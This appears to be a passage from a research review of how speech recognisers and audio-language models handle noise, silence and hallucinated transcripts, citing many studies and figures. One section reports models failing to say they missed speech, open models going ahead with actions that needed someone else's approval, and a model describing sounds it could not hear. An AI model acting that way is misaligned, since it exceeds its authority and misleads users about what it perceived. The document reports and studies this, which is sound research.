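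Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, compared Whisper large-v3 with a CTC recogniser on 8,732 short clips of city sounds from UrbanSound8K. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and the CTC recogniser did so for 13.52%. The gap is consistent with Whisper's tendency to continue text being largely responsible, although the two models differ in more than their decoders.

*Whisper-AT* (2023) found that the vectors from Whisper's encoder represent background noise in detail, even though Whisper transcribes well in noise. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that a linear boundary can separate the encoder's activations for clips that lead to hallucinations from those for other clips. The information needed to avoid many hallucinated transcripts is therefore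 present before the decoder writes anything.

### Whisper on recordings without speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech. They took 292,016 of these from four sound collections, after removing everything tagged as music, speech, singing or another human voice. The other 9,301 files contained 0.1 to 30 seconds of silence, white noise or pink noise, with the noise at −30 to −2 dBFS.

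Barański and colleagues found that Whisper wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, cite this figure as the share of transcripts that weren't empty, which is accurate except that Barański and colleagues ignored outputs with only punctuation or symbols. The figure isn't a general rate for Whisper, because about 84% of the files came from one collection, AudioSet, and the result also depends on settings. On UrbanSound8K, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got text for 76% of clips, while Wang and colleagues got it for 99.97% with the same model. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded any transcript when Whisper gave the no-speech marker a probability above 0.6, while Wang and colleagues counted every output that wasn't empty.

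The same few phrases recurred often, with "thank you" making up 24.8% of the hallucinated transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Others credited a subtitling community, a sign that Whisper had learned from video captions. A few were obscene, and some, such as "meow", resembled the sound. Animal noises were the most likely to cause loops.

Duration had a large effect on how often Whisper hallucinated text. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 of the sounds to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. At most 31% of these hallucinated transcripts matched the text for the original file, so the sound alone does not determine the words. The low rate at ten seconds may be peculiar to these 200 sounds, because in another of their experiments, with 8,272 ten-second clips, the rate was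 between 31% and 49% for every category of sound.

Newer recognisers built on large language models also produce text from noise. On a set of noise recordings assembled for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's model, which learns to recognise uncertain audio, did so for 4.5%.

### Hallucinated text in recordings of speech

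Most recordings sent to a recogniser contain some speech, so Barański and colleagues also tested speech surrounded by other sounds. They chose 80 Common Voice recordings, about ten seconds long on average, that Whisper transcribed correctly. They added 1, 10, 20 or 30 seconds of non-speech sound before the speech, after it or on both sides. In half the versions, noise also overlapped the speech, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 dB. Combining the 80 recordings with 200 sounds in 26 arrangements gives 416,000 files, but only 80 different utterances.

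Noise over the speech made little difference to how often Whisper hallucinated. Without added sound before or after the speech, 0.3% of the noisy recordings produced a detectable hallucination. When 30 seconds of sound was added, the share was 44.5% without noise over the speech and 46.1% with it. Whisper divides audio into 30-second segments, and Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules it uses for longer files contribute to the problem. Padding with silence led to hallucinations in 17.1% of files, nearly as many as padding with sound (21.1%). Their detector caught only loops and phrases on a list of known hallucinations, so it would have missed a new sentence that Whisper produced only once.

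Research on real speech had already identified pauses as a risk. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the researchers transcribed more than 13,000 clips and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1%. About 38% of these, or roughly one clip in 260 overall, were potentially harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

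Hallucinations were more common for people who spent a larger share of the recording not speaking. In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and the killing of several people. The 1% rate describes the Whisper service of that time and may not apply to current recognisers, but it shows that hallucinations can appear in recordings of people talking.

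### Why word error rate misses hallucinated transcripts

If nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript has no words to divide by, so the word error rate is undefined. Researchers often add up the errors and words over a whole test set before dividing, but this can hide false transcripts of silence. Suppose a recogniser makes 400 errors in 1,000 recordings of ten words each, a rate of 4%. If the test also includes ten silent recordings and the recogniser writes "thanks for watching" for each, the rate rises only to 4.3%.

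Hallucinations can also make the error rate misleadingly high. When Whisper repeated a phrase many times, de Oliveira and colleagues sometimes found over 20 times as many errors as words spoken. A few such files can dominate an average, so the researchers capped the error for each file at 100%. The cap made the average more stable but removed most of the evidence of the repetition.

For recordings without speech, Wang and colleagues report the hallucination rate, which is the share of recordings that produce any text. This measure counts the word "so" the same as an invented threat, and "so" made up 55.2% of Whisper's transcripts on UrbanSound8K. They therefore also report that 8.5% of the hallucinated transcripts were longer than five tokens.

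### Repairs and their costs

Barański and colleagues repaired transcripts by deleting loops and any phrase on their list of known hallucinations. This cut the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1% on speech padded with new sounds. The list must leave out phrases that people often say, so this method cannot remove "thank you", the most common hallucination. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list in the same way, Whisper's hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

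The decoder draws on earlier tokens through components called attention heads. Wang and colleagues switched these heads off one at a time and found three that contributed most to hallucinations. They then retrained only those three on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on speech rose to 100%.

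Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed Whisper's internal activations without any retraining. They recorded the decoder's activations for non-speech clips that produced text and for clips that did not, and found the main directions in which the two groups differed. During transcription, they removed the part of each activation that lay along those directions:

new activation = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the original activation, the rows of B are the directions, and α sets the strength of the change. The change raises the probability of the no-speech marker, so Whisper discards more false transcripts. A gated version applies the change only if that probability is already at least 5%.

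The table shows results for Whisper large-v3. The starting rates differ because the two teams used different settings.

| Repair | Hallucination rate, UrbanSound8K | Word error rate, easier audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads switched off (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
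| Projection on all audio (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 5.87% → 13.13% |
| Gated projection (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |

Applying the projection to all audio makes Whisper reject more than 10% of audiobook recordings as non-speech. The gated version rejects 2.86% of the easier recordings and 1.40% of the harder ones. Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted features in the encoder, which lowered large-v3's hallucination rate on their non-speech test set from 86.88% to 27.33%. They describe the resulting loss of accuracy on speech as small.

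Another approach is to run a separate speech detector and pass on only the audio it classifies as speech. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison, a version of Whisper with a detector had an average hallucination rate of 5.24%, close to the 4.09% for gated projection. It rejected none of the audiobook recordings and had lower word error rates than either kind of projection. On Barański's padded speech, the Silero detector reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%, and adding the phrase list reduced it to 6.5%. But detectors let some noise through. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for Silero on a collection of environmental sounds.

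A detector can also discard real speech, and audiobooks are a poor test of that because narrators speak clearly. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on normal and whispered speech. Whisper with a speech detector had a word error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispered speech, mostly because it omitted 39.1% of the words. Another Whisper system in the same test had an error rate of 2.1% on whispered speech.

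## How noise changes the understanding of spoken requests

How well a language model understands a noisy request depends on which words the noise destroys and how easily the model can infer them from context. A model can therefore answer correctly from a transcript full of mistakes but fail because of an error in a single syllable. Whether the model works from a transcript or from the sound may also matter, but experiments have produced conflicting results about which works better.

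### Why word errors and answer errors come apart

People usually say more than a listener needs. If noise hides "the" or the end of "tomorrow", the other words tend to make the meaning clear, and context can help too. A model answering questions about a king's life can probably still find the coronation date if it recognizes only "what year" and "crowned".

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, measured the size of this effect. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added recorded noise at 20 to −10 dB and transcribed the result with Whisper large-v3. They counted transcription errors by character instead of by word because word boundaries in Korean are ambiguous. A language model received each transcript and an undamaged written passage that contained the answer. They scored its answers by F1, which measures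 overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.819 on the original written questions.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Character error rate | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 3.2% | 0.813 |
| 5 dB | 6.9% | 0.795 |
| 0 dB | 11.4% | 0.761 |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 0.666 |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 0.518 |

At −10 dB the character error rate was about 50%, but the model kept 63% of its score on the written questions. The intact passage must have helped, so a voice assistant given only the spoken question would probably do worse.

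Larger language models did not make up for the missing words. The four that Jung and Choi tested kept between 63% and 71% of their own scores at −10 dB, and the two largest were in the middle of that range. The overall scores in *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests for voice assistants, give little support to its suggestion that stronger language models are more resilient to recogniser errors. GPT-4o lost 2.3 points when Whisper's transcripts of spoken requests replaced written requests, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.4.

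A single wrong character in the transcript could lower answer scores as much as heavy noise. Jung and Choi found 1,206 cases with exactly one wrong character, and their average answer score was 0.647, slightly below the average at −5 dB, where the character error rate was about 26%. Many Korean words of Chinese origin are built from one-syllable parts, each written as one character, so one wrong character can produce a different word. In an example translated into English, a question about the calendar of "the Qing dynasty" became one about "the first dynasty". Some of the low scores may have another cause, since questions with unusual names could be hard for both the recogniser and the language model.

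Jung and Choi also tried adding a note to the prompt to tell the models that the question came from a speech recogniser and ask them to infer what the speaker meant. The note changed the average score by less than 0.01 for three of the language models and lowered it by 0.037 for the fourth. This is not very surprising, because such a warning doesn't identify which words are wrong.

Billa's experiments with clean English audio show that the effect of misrecognised words depends on the task. Replacing Whisper large with a much smaller version hardly affected the cascade's answers on topics, sentiment and commonsense questions. When Ultravox and its matched cascade chose the same wrong topic for a news item, both had recognised the words correctly in 81% of cases, so those errors came from the language model's reasoning. For sentiment, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript. A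 news item usually contains several clues to its topic, whereas the verdict of a film review can depend on one "not". A single word also mattered in a question about where a mountie might be at a subway station. Both systems recognised "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York City instead of Toronto.

When a model answers a noisy request wrongly, it may have misheard the request, or it might have failed even with perfect audio. Checking which happened requires the model's answer to the correct text of the same request.

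### What a transcript discards

A recogniser normally passes on one best guess and throws away the evidence for the alternatives. Billa defines the value of what it throws away as the acoustic surplus:

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The recogniser computes the transcript from the audio alone, so the transcript cannot contain more information about the answer than the audio does, and the surplus cannot be negative. The surplus is close to zero when clear speech leads to an accurate transcript and the task depends only on the words. Noise can increase it, because the audio may still contain weak evidence for the right word when the recogniser has chosen the wrong one.

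Suppose someone says "Heat down" to a smart-home system, and noise makes "feet" a slightly better match for the sound, at 55% to 45%. A recogniser that uses only the sound writes "Feet down", and the language model then has to detect the mistake from the text. A model with access to the sound could combine it with how often people use each word in commands. If smart-home commands mention heat 50 times as often as feet, the odds become 45/55 × 50, or about 41 to 1, in favour of "heat".

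An ideal audio-language model would therefore do at least as well as any cascade, but a real one may do worse because it has to learn to use ambiguous sounds and may have been trained with less noise than a good recogniser was.

### Tests that favour cascades

Billa added babble to synthetic speech in two voices. At 0 dB, the loudest babble level, a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. The audio-language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

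Noise reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the most, although it had been the most accurate in clean audio. Its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the cascade's fell by only 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind, so a developer who compared the two only in clean audio would have chosen the less accurate one for noisy conditions.

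Billa credits the cascade's resilience to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. That cannot fully explain the result, because Qwen2-Audio was less resilient than the cascade even though, according to Chen and colleagues, its speech encoder also comes from Whisper large-v3. Either later training made Qwen2-Audio's encoder less robust, or its language model handled the encoder's noisy output badly. Comparing Gemini with the cascade cannot isolate the effect of the audio path, because their language models also differ.

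Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with a wider range of requests. They simulated conditions such as echoes, distant microphones and signal distortion, and found cascades more robust than the audio-language models they tested. But the open audio-language models of that time already did badly on clear speech. A cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.1 overall on the spoken tests, while the best open audio-language model scored 55.7. Most of the open models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions. One of them, LLaMA-Omni, had the same speech encoder and language model as the cascade but scored only 37.5 overall, probably because of its additional training or the way the two parts were connected. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.4 when it processed audio directly and 87.2 as part of a cascade.

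Cascades also seem to work better for voice search. In *SQuTR* (2026), a test of document search with spoken queries, the strongest system scored 0.803 on typed Chinese queries, 0.776 on clean speech and 0.730 in heavy noise. Models that matched the audio to documents directly scored lower than strong cascades.

### Tests that favour audio-language models

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, found the opposite for spoken commands. Semantic parsing turns a command into a structured instruction that software can carry out. For "Heat down", the correct output names an action (decrease) and an object (heat). The researchers compared the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5. The language models were about the same size, and the researchers tested both in versions with 3 and 7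 billion parameters.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model in both systems on the same written commands and correct outputs. This training included no speech, so the audio-language model had to process speech using what it had learned from text. They then tested both systems on two public collections of home commands and a private one with 42 possible functions, adding babble made from three to seven voices at 15 to 0 dB.

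The larger audio-language model beat its cascade on every collection at 0 dB. For the private commands, it produced exactly the right function call 55.3% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the cascade, though the two were almost equal in clean audio. The smaller audio-language model was slightly worse than its cascade on these commands in clean audio and mild noise, but better at 5 dB and below.

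In this test, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" at 5 dB as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to deactivate an object called "feet". The audio-language model lowered the heat. In another case, Whisper transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately", and the cascade switched off privacy mode.

The audio-language models had less of an advantage in picking out names and other details. With the 3-billion-parameter versions, the two systems' scores on this were almost identical at 0 dB (20.2 and 20.4 out of 100). When someone asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed the request correctly and the cascade chose rap, but the audio-language model identified a request for music and chose rock. A model could similarly recognise that a request is about mixing household cleaners but confuse the names of the products.

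Jung and Choi also found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher than a cascade with a similar language model. On their Korean questions, its score fell from 0.850 in clean audio to 0.630 at −10 dB, while the cascade's fell from 0.813 to 0.518. The difference is partly unrelated to speech recognition, because Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher on clean speech than the cascade's language model did on the original written questions (0.819). But noise also lowered its score less, by 26% compared with 36% for the cascade.

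*EVA-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents, which carry out tasks during a spoken conversation. Background noise reduced the rate of completed tasks by an average of 10 percentage points for cascades and 4 points for systems that process speech directly. With noise and an accent together, the cascades lost 19 points and the direct systems no more than 5, though the direct systems got worse in other ways, such as the timing of their turns. Accents and noise caused significant losses on 11% of the measures for the most robust cascade and 87% for the least robust.

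### What could explain the disagreement

The table compares results for clean audio with results at 0 dB. The noise was babble except in the Korean test. All the figures from Choi and colleagues are for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Cascade, clean → 0 dB | Audio-language model, clean → 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, accuracy (Billa, Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 88.4% → 85.8% | 90.4% → 80.2% |
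| Simple home commands, all parts correct (Choi and colleagues) | 98.3% → 60.2% | 99.3% → 65.8% |
| Purpose of varied home requests, accuracy (Choi and colleagues) | 82.0% → 26.1% | 86.0% → 33.3% |
| Details in the same varied requests, F1 × 100 (Choi and colleagues) | 59.8 → 20.7 | 65.1 → 22.4 |
| Function calls, all parts correct (Choi and colleagues) | 89.7% → 44.8% | 90.2% → 55.3% |
| Korean questions about a passage, F1 × 100 (Jung and Choi) | 81.3 → 76.1 | 85.0 → 81.4 |

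All three studies used Whisper large-v3, so the choice of recogniser cannot explain the disagreement. But Whisper performed much better in some tests than in others. At 0 dB, the cascade lost at most 4.2 points in Billa's tests but 38 to 56 points in Choi's on the three measures that scored whole commands or their purpose, even though both studies took their babble from the same collection of recordings.

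The speech itself probably explains much of this. Billa's synthetic voices were clear, and the sentences usually contained several clues. Choi's test recordings came from real speakers, and a command such as "Heat down" offers almost no context. The scoring also matters, because random guessing gets the sentiment of a film review right half the time but has little chance of getting a complete command right.

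If Whisper still transcribes most of the important words, the original sound adds little. Whisper failed often in Choi's tests, so there was more for an audio-language model to recover. This difference could explain why Billa's models gained nothing from the sound, but not why they did worse than the cascade.

Differences between the models are a likely reason for that. Billa tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, while Choi's team and Jung and Choi tested only Qwen2.5-Omni, which may handle noise better. Fine-tuning is a less convincing explanation, because Jung and Choi found an advantage for Qwen2.5-Omni without fine-tuning. But the two Qwen2.5-Omni studies also share authors, so they don't independently confirm each other. *EVA-Bench* supports their findings with other systems, though it compares whole products that differ in many ways.

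Running Qwen2.5-Omni on Billa's film reviews and Gemini on Choi's commands would help to show whether cascades or audio-language models understand speech better in noise. This is still unknown, so researchers who compare how often the two designs refuse requests in noise need to measure what each system understood.

Noise may also matter less for tasks that do not depend on particular words. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) used audio-language models to compare recordings, for example to decide which of two speakers talked faster or gave the better reply. They report that the models' performance held up well in noise.

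### Measuring noise inside a model

A signal-to-noise ratio describes the audio but not how strongly a particular model reacts to it. In *SEE*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that reaction directly with Signal Embedding Energy, which estimates how much of a model's internal activity lies along directions associated with noise.

They first played a model clean recordings and recordings of pure noise, and averaged the model's activations over time for each recording. They then used singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, on the clean and noisy groups separately. From the main noise directions, they kept those that were nearly at right angles to every main direction in the clean group. For a new recording, the score of one layer is:

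score = average over time of ‖aQ‖² ÷ ‖a‖²

Here a is the model's activation at one moment, and the columns of Q are the noise directions. If an activation has length 10 and the part along the noise directions has length 1, the score at that moment is 1² ÷ 10², or 1%. The final score is an average over the later layers of the audio encoder, where clean speech and noise differ most clearly.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o and Step-Audio 2 mini on transcription and on multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. As the noise grew louder, the scores generally rose and the models' success fell, with a steeper drop below about 10 dB. The correlation between score and success was between −0.96 and −1.00, and the researchers summarise its strength as 0.98.

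"Success" here means that the model gave the same answer as it did with clean audio, correct or not. At −10 dB, the three models did so for 73% to 80% of the questions about speech. These figures do not show that the models understood that much of the speech, since some answers would match by chance or because the model could infer them from the question. The multiple-choice questions were given as text, so noise never affected the request itself.

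The high correlation also needs careful interpretation, because both quantities change as noise gets louder, which makes a strong correlation across noise levels easy to obtain. Some detailed results do not fit the pattern. For Qwen2.5-Omni with Gaussian noise, the average score rose from 1.84 without added noise to 2.01 at 10 dB, then fell to 1.77 at −10 dB, the loudest noise.

Noise-removal software shows more clearly that a low score does not guarantee that the model understood the recording. On speech at −10 dB, one method, wavelet denoising, lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 1.63 to 0.40, below its score of 0.66 for clean speech. The share of unchanged answers also fell, from 77.7% to 68.0%. The software had removed what the measure detects but damaged something else that the model needed.

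All four noise-removal methods worsened the speech results for all three models, much as de Oliveira and colleagues found with transcripts. Zhang and colleagues instead subtracted the noise directions from the models' activations. At −10 dB, this raised the share of unchanged answers about speech by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points compared with leaving the noise alone. They suggest the gain is small because subtracting noise cannot restore information the noise has destroyed.

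### Whether models admit that they did not hear

When a voice assistant misses part of a request, asking the speaker to repeat it, as a person might, would prevent many wrong answers. It would also help researchers distinguish recognition failures from refusals. If the model guesses instead, researchers have to work out what it recognized.

Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MSI-Bench*, tested this with conversations between several people. In 96 English cases, the fact needed for the answer came up only in background speech, while other people talked in the foreground. The researchers mixed each case at seven levels, from background speech 8 dB louder than the foreground (+8 dB) to 8 dB quieter (−8 dB). Three people did the same task.

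At +8 dB, the human listeners caught the background detail 98.5% of the time on average, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in this test, caught it 62.5% of the time. At −8 dB the gap disappeared, with the listeners at 15.5% and Gemini at 15.6%. The models' disadvantage was therefore greatest when people could still hear the words easily.

Gemini also became less likely to report that it had missed something as the noise got louder. At +8 dB it missed the detail in 36 of 96 cases and reported 16 of those misses (44.4%). At −8 dB it missed 81 and reported only 5 (6.2%), so unreported misses rose from 20 to 76. For OpenAI's GPT Audio 1.5, the share of misses reported fell from 23.3% to 10.5%, though chance could explain a difference of that size. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 reported between 42% and 56% of its misses at every level, with no clear trend, so louder noise does not always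 make a model less likely to report its misses.

Some wrong answers came from the foreground conversation. Across the three models, the share of replies that gave a louder, irrelevant fact instead of the background one rose from 6.9% at +8 dB to 18.4% at −8 dB. Such a reply can sound confident and relevant because someone did say those words. A model may also have failed to detect the background speech at all, which would have left it with no sign that anything was missing. Hiss over a single speaker's request might be easier to notice.

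In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. They gave recordings and written questions about them to Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, and asked the models to reason step by step. They then repeated the test with white noise at 20 to −20 dB and with complete silence. At −20 dB the original recording is almost impossible to make out.

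The accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni held up until about 0 dB and then fell sharply. A judge model rated how closely each model's reasoning in noise matched its reasoning for the original recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On one set of questions, Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 4.44 at 20 dB, 3.57 at −20 dB and 3.65 with complete silence. It often kept describing sounds it could no longer have heard. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could not hear anything, and at −20 dB its reasoning matched the original less closely than Audio Flamingo 3's did on all six sets of questions. For animal sounds, for example, it averaged 2.45, compared with 2.89 for Audio Flamingo 3.

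These ratings are only indirect evidence that the model invents sounds. Reasoning that mostly restates the written question will match the original even if the model describes no sounds. A low rating can mean either that the model reported hearing nothing or that it invented something different. Counting the model's statements about absent sounds would test this more directly.

### Replacing the audio with its transcript

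To separate mishearing from failures of judgement, Xiong and colleagues also replaced the audio of a conversation with an accurate transcript that named each speaker, then reran the otherwise identical test. If a model then succeeds, its original failure probably came from the audio, but if it still fails, hearing was not the only problem.

They applied this to two kinds of situation in which a model sometimes has to decline. In one, a person asks for information that the model should keep from them, such as the details of a surprise gift. In the other, a person asks for an action that only someone else can approve. Gemma 4-12B, without extended reasoning, behaved correctly in 43% of the approval cases and 39% of the secrecy cases when it heard the audio, and in 84% and 85% when it had the transcript. Most of the apparent poor judgement came from the model's failure to follow who had said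 what.

Google's two Gemini models improved by at most 10.4 percentage points with the transcript and still failed 10% to 22% of the cases. In some of the approval cases, the person in charge never expressed a view, so the model should have waited. The open models went ahead in 28.6% of these cases with audio and in 33.3% with the transcript. Mishearing cannot explain the failures that occurred with an accurate transcript.

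## Silence and noise beside a written request

When noise covers a spoken request, a model may answer differently or refuse simply because it misheard. Researchers can rule this out by typing the request, which keeps every word legible, and supplying the noise as a separate audio clip. An audio-language model accepts both at once, for example the typed question "Which cleaners should I not mix?" together with five seconds of hiss.

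Comparing a typed question with and without audio doesn't separate the effect of the sound from the effect of adding a clip. Even a silent clip adds vectors to the model's input, and the model may treat the clip as something it has to comment on. Testing whether the sound matters also requires comparing silence with noise.

### Arithmetic and science questions with silence

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six open audio-language models written questions from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), ARC-Challenge (science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The models received each question under four conditions: alone, with five seconds of silence, with five seconds of Gaussian noise at −40 dBFS, and with a clip from FSD50K, a collection of recorded sounds and music. Four of the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so random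 sampling could not change their answers.

The researchers measured accuracy and the influence rate:

influence rate = (answers that went from right to wrong + answers that went from wrong to right) ÷ all questions

On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 79.15% right both without audio and with silence. Its influence rate, the share of questions where adding silence changed whether the answer was right, was 10.16%, or 134 questions. Since accuracy stayed the same, 67 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 67 from wrong to right. The influence rate doesn't count cases where one wrong answer replaced another, so the number of changed answers was probably higher.

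Elsewhere, accuracy usually fell slightly. Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on ARC dropped from 78.8% to 76.3% with silence and 74.4% with noise. Answers were less stable on MMLU than on the other two benchmarks, and larger models changed fewer answers than smaller ones of the same design.

On GSM8K and ARC, accuracy fell and the influence rate rose as the noise got louder (from −60 to −20 dBFS) and as the clips got longer (from 1 to 30 seconds). Longer silent clips had the same effect. They contain no more sound than shorter ones, but they give the model many more vectors to process.

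Replacing silence with noise also changed fewer answers than adding silence to a text-only request. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K, 5.7% of answers switched between correct and incorrect when noise replaced silence, compared with 10.2% when silence was added. The figures for Phi-4-Multimodal were 8.3% and 13.0%. With noise this quiet, the presence of a clip seems to affect answers more than its content does.

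Li and colleagues also raised the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely to appear, and the influence rate on GSM8K rose sharply. Much of that rise would probably occur without any audio, because a model that samples at a high temperature can answer the same question differently each time. Accuracy also fell more steeply when audio was present, which is better evidence that the audio hurt performance.

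### How many answers would have changed anyway

An influence rate of 10% means little unless the answers would otherwise have stayed the same, and greedy decoding does not guarantee that. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order depends partly on how many requests the inference software is processing together. A tiny difference can swap the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens, and the rest of the answer may then change.

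In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a small language model alone and in batches of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, all with the top two candidates' scores within 0.05 of each other. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. Such changes are rare per token, but a worked solution has many tokens, and 53.8% of the solutions in their GSM8K experiment differed between the two batch sizes. The effect is also erratic. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's answer to one prompt changed from the 58th token onward when the software processed eight copies together, but not when it processed 32 or 128.

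A different solution can still reach the same final answer, and the influence rate counts only changes between right and wrong answers. Rounding alone would therefore probably produce a rate well below 53.8%.

Li and colleagues do not report a second run without audio, so their figures do not establish how many of the 134 changes silence caused. The difference between the silence and noise results gives a rough upper limit on variation between runs, because it includes that variation. It was only 5.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so silence probably caused some of the 10.2%. It is not a strict limit because the silence and noise clips were equally long, and rounding may vary more between inputs of different lengths. Running the text-only questions twice would settle the question, as would using 32-bit numbers, which almost eliminated such variation in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources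 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

A fall in accuracy is better evidence of an effect than a count of changed answers, because rounding should not produce more wrong answers than right ones. When Phi-4-Multimodal was given noise alongside the 1,172 ARC questions, 123 answers went from right to wrong and 71 from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 tries.

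Irrelevant text can have a similar effect to irrelevant audio. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that vision-language models generally performed worse on questions about images when they also received unrelated encyclopedia text. Their performance fell further when the prompt presented the text as possibly related to the image.

### Environmental sounds and unrelated speech

In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Xu and Dou (2026) repeated the test with four of the six models on all the ARC questions and all 14,042 MMLU questions. They used clips of environmental sound from FSD50K and five-second clips of people reading unrelated books. They also counted every change of answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The table shows their MMLU results, with environmental sound before speech.

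| Model | Accuracy without audio | Accuracy with sound / speech | Influence rate | Any change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.4% | 67.6% / 66.0% | 11.8% / 13.7% | 16.1% / 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 60.4% | 59.8% / 59.0% | 15.2% / 17.8% | 21.6% / 25.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 64.0% | 57.3% / 57.3% | 29.4% / 30.0% | 39.6% / 40.5% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 57.8% | 58.0% / 56.6% | 27.4% / 28.4% | 37.5% / 39.5% |

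Speech had a higher influence rate than environmental sound for every model on both benchmarks. Stray words are easier for a model to mistake for part of the request than the sound of rain is. Some changes in Voxtral's answers came from random sampling at a low temperature, not from the audio.

The influence rate also depends on details of the set-up. For Phi-4-Multimodal on ARC with FSD50K clips, Li and colleagues found a rate of 16.2%, while Sun and colleagues found 22.5%. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the two teams almost agreed (11.4% and 11.8%).

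Most of the answers that changed had only a narrow lead before the audio was added. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Sun and colleagues measured how far the correct answer's score was above the other answers' scores without audio. The average lead was 0.21 for questions that went from right to wrong and 3.74 for questions that stayed right. Activity in the late audio layers was almost equally strong in both groups. Whether an answer changed therefore depended much more on the size of that lead than on how strongly the model reacted to the sound.

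Rounding can also change answers in near-ties, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the audio was responsible. An intervention on the audio gives more direct evidence. Reducing the output of one late audio layer to a quarter or a tenth of its normal strength lowered the influence rate in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and type of sound. The drop was only 0.4 to 4.0 percentage points, and in some of the ARC tests it was within the range of chance. The audio seems to cause some of the changes, but most remained after the layer was weakened.

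### Prompts and majority votes

Li and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an instruction to focus on the text or audio with useful information. The other was self-consistency, in which the model answers eight times at a temperature of 0.5 and the most common answer is used. The table shows influence rates with silence, each relative to the same method without audio.

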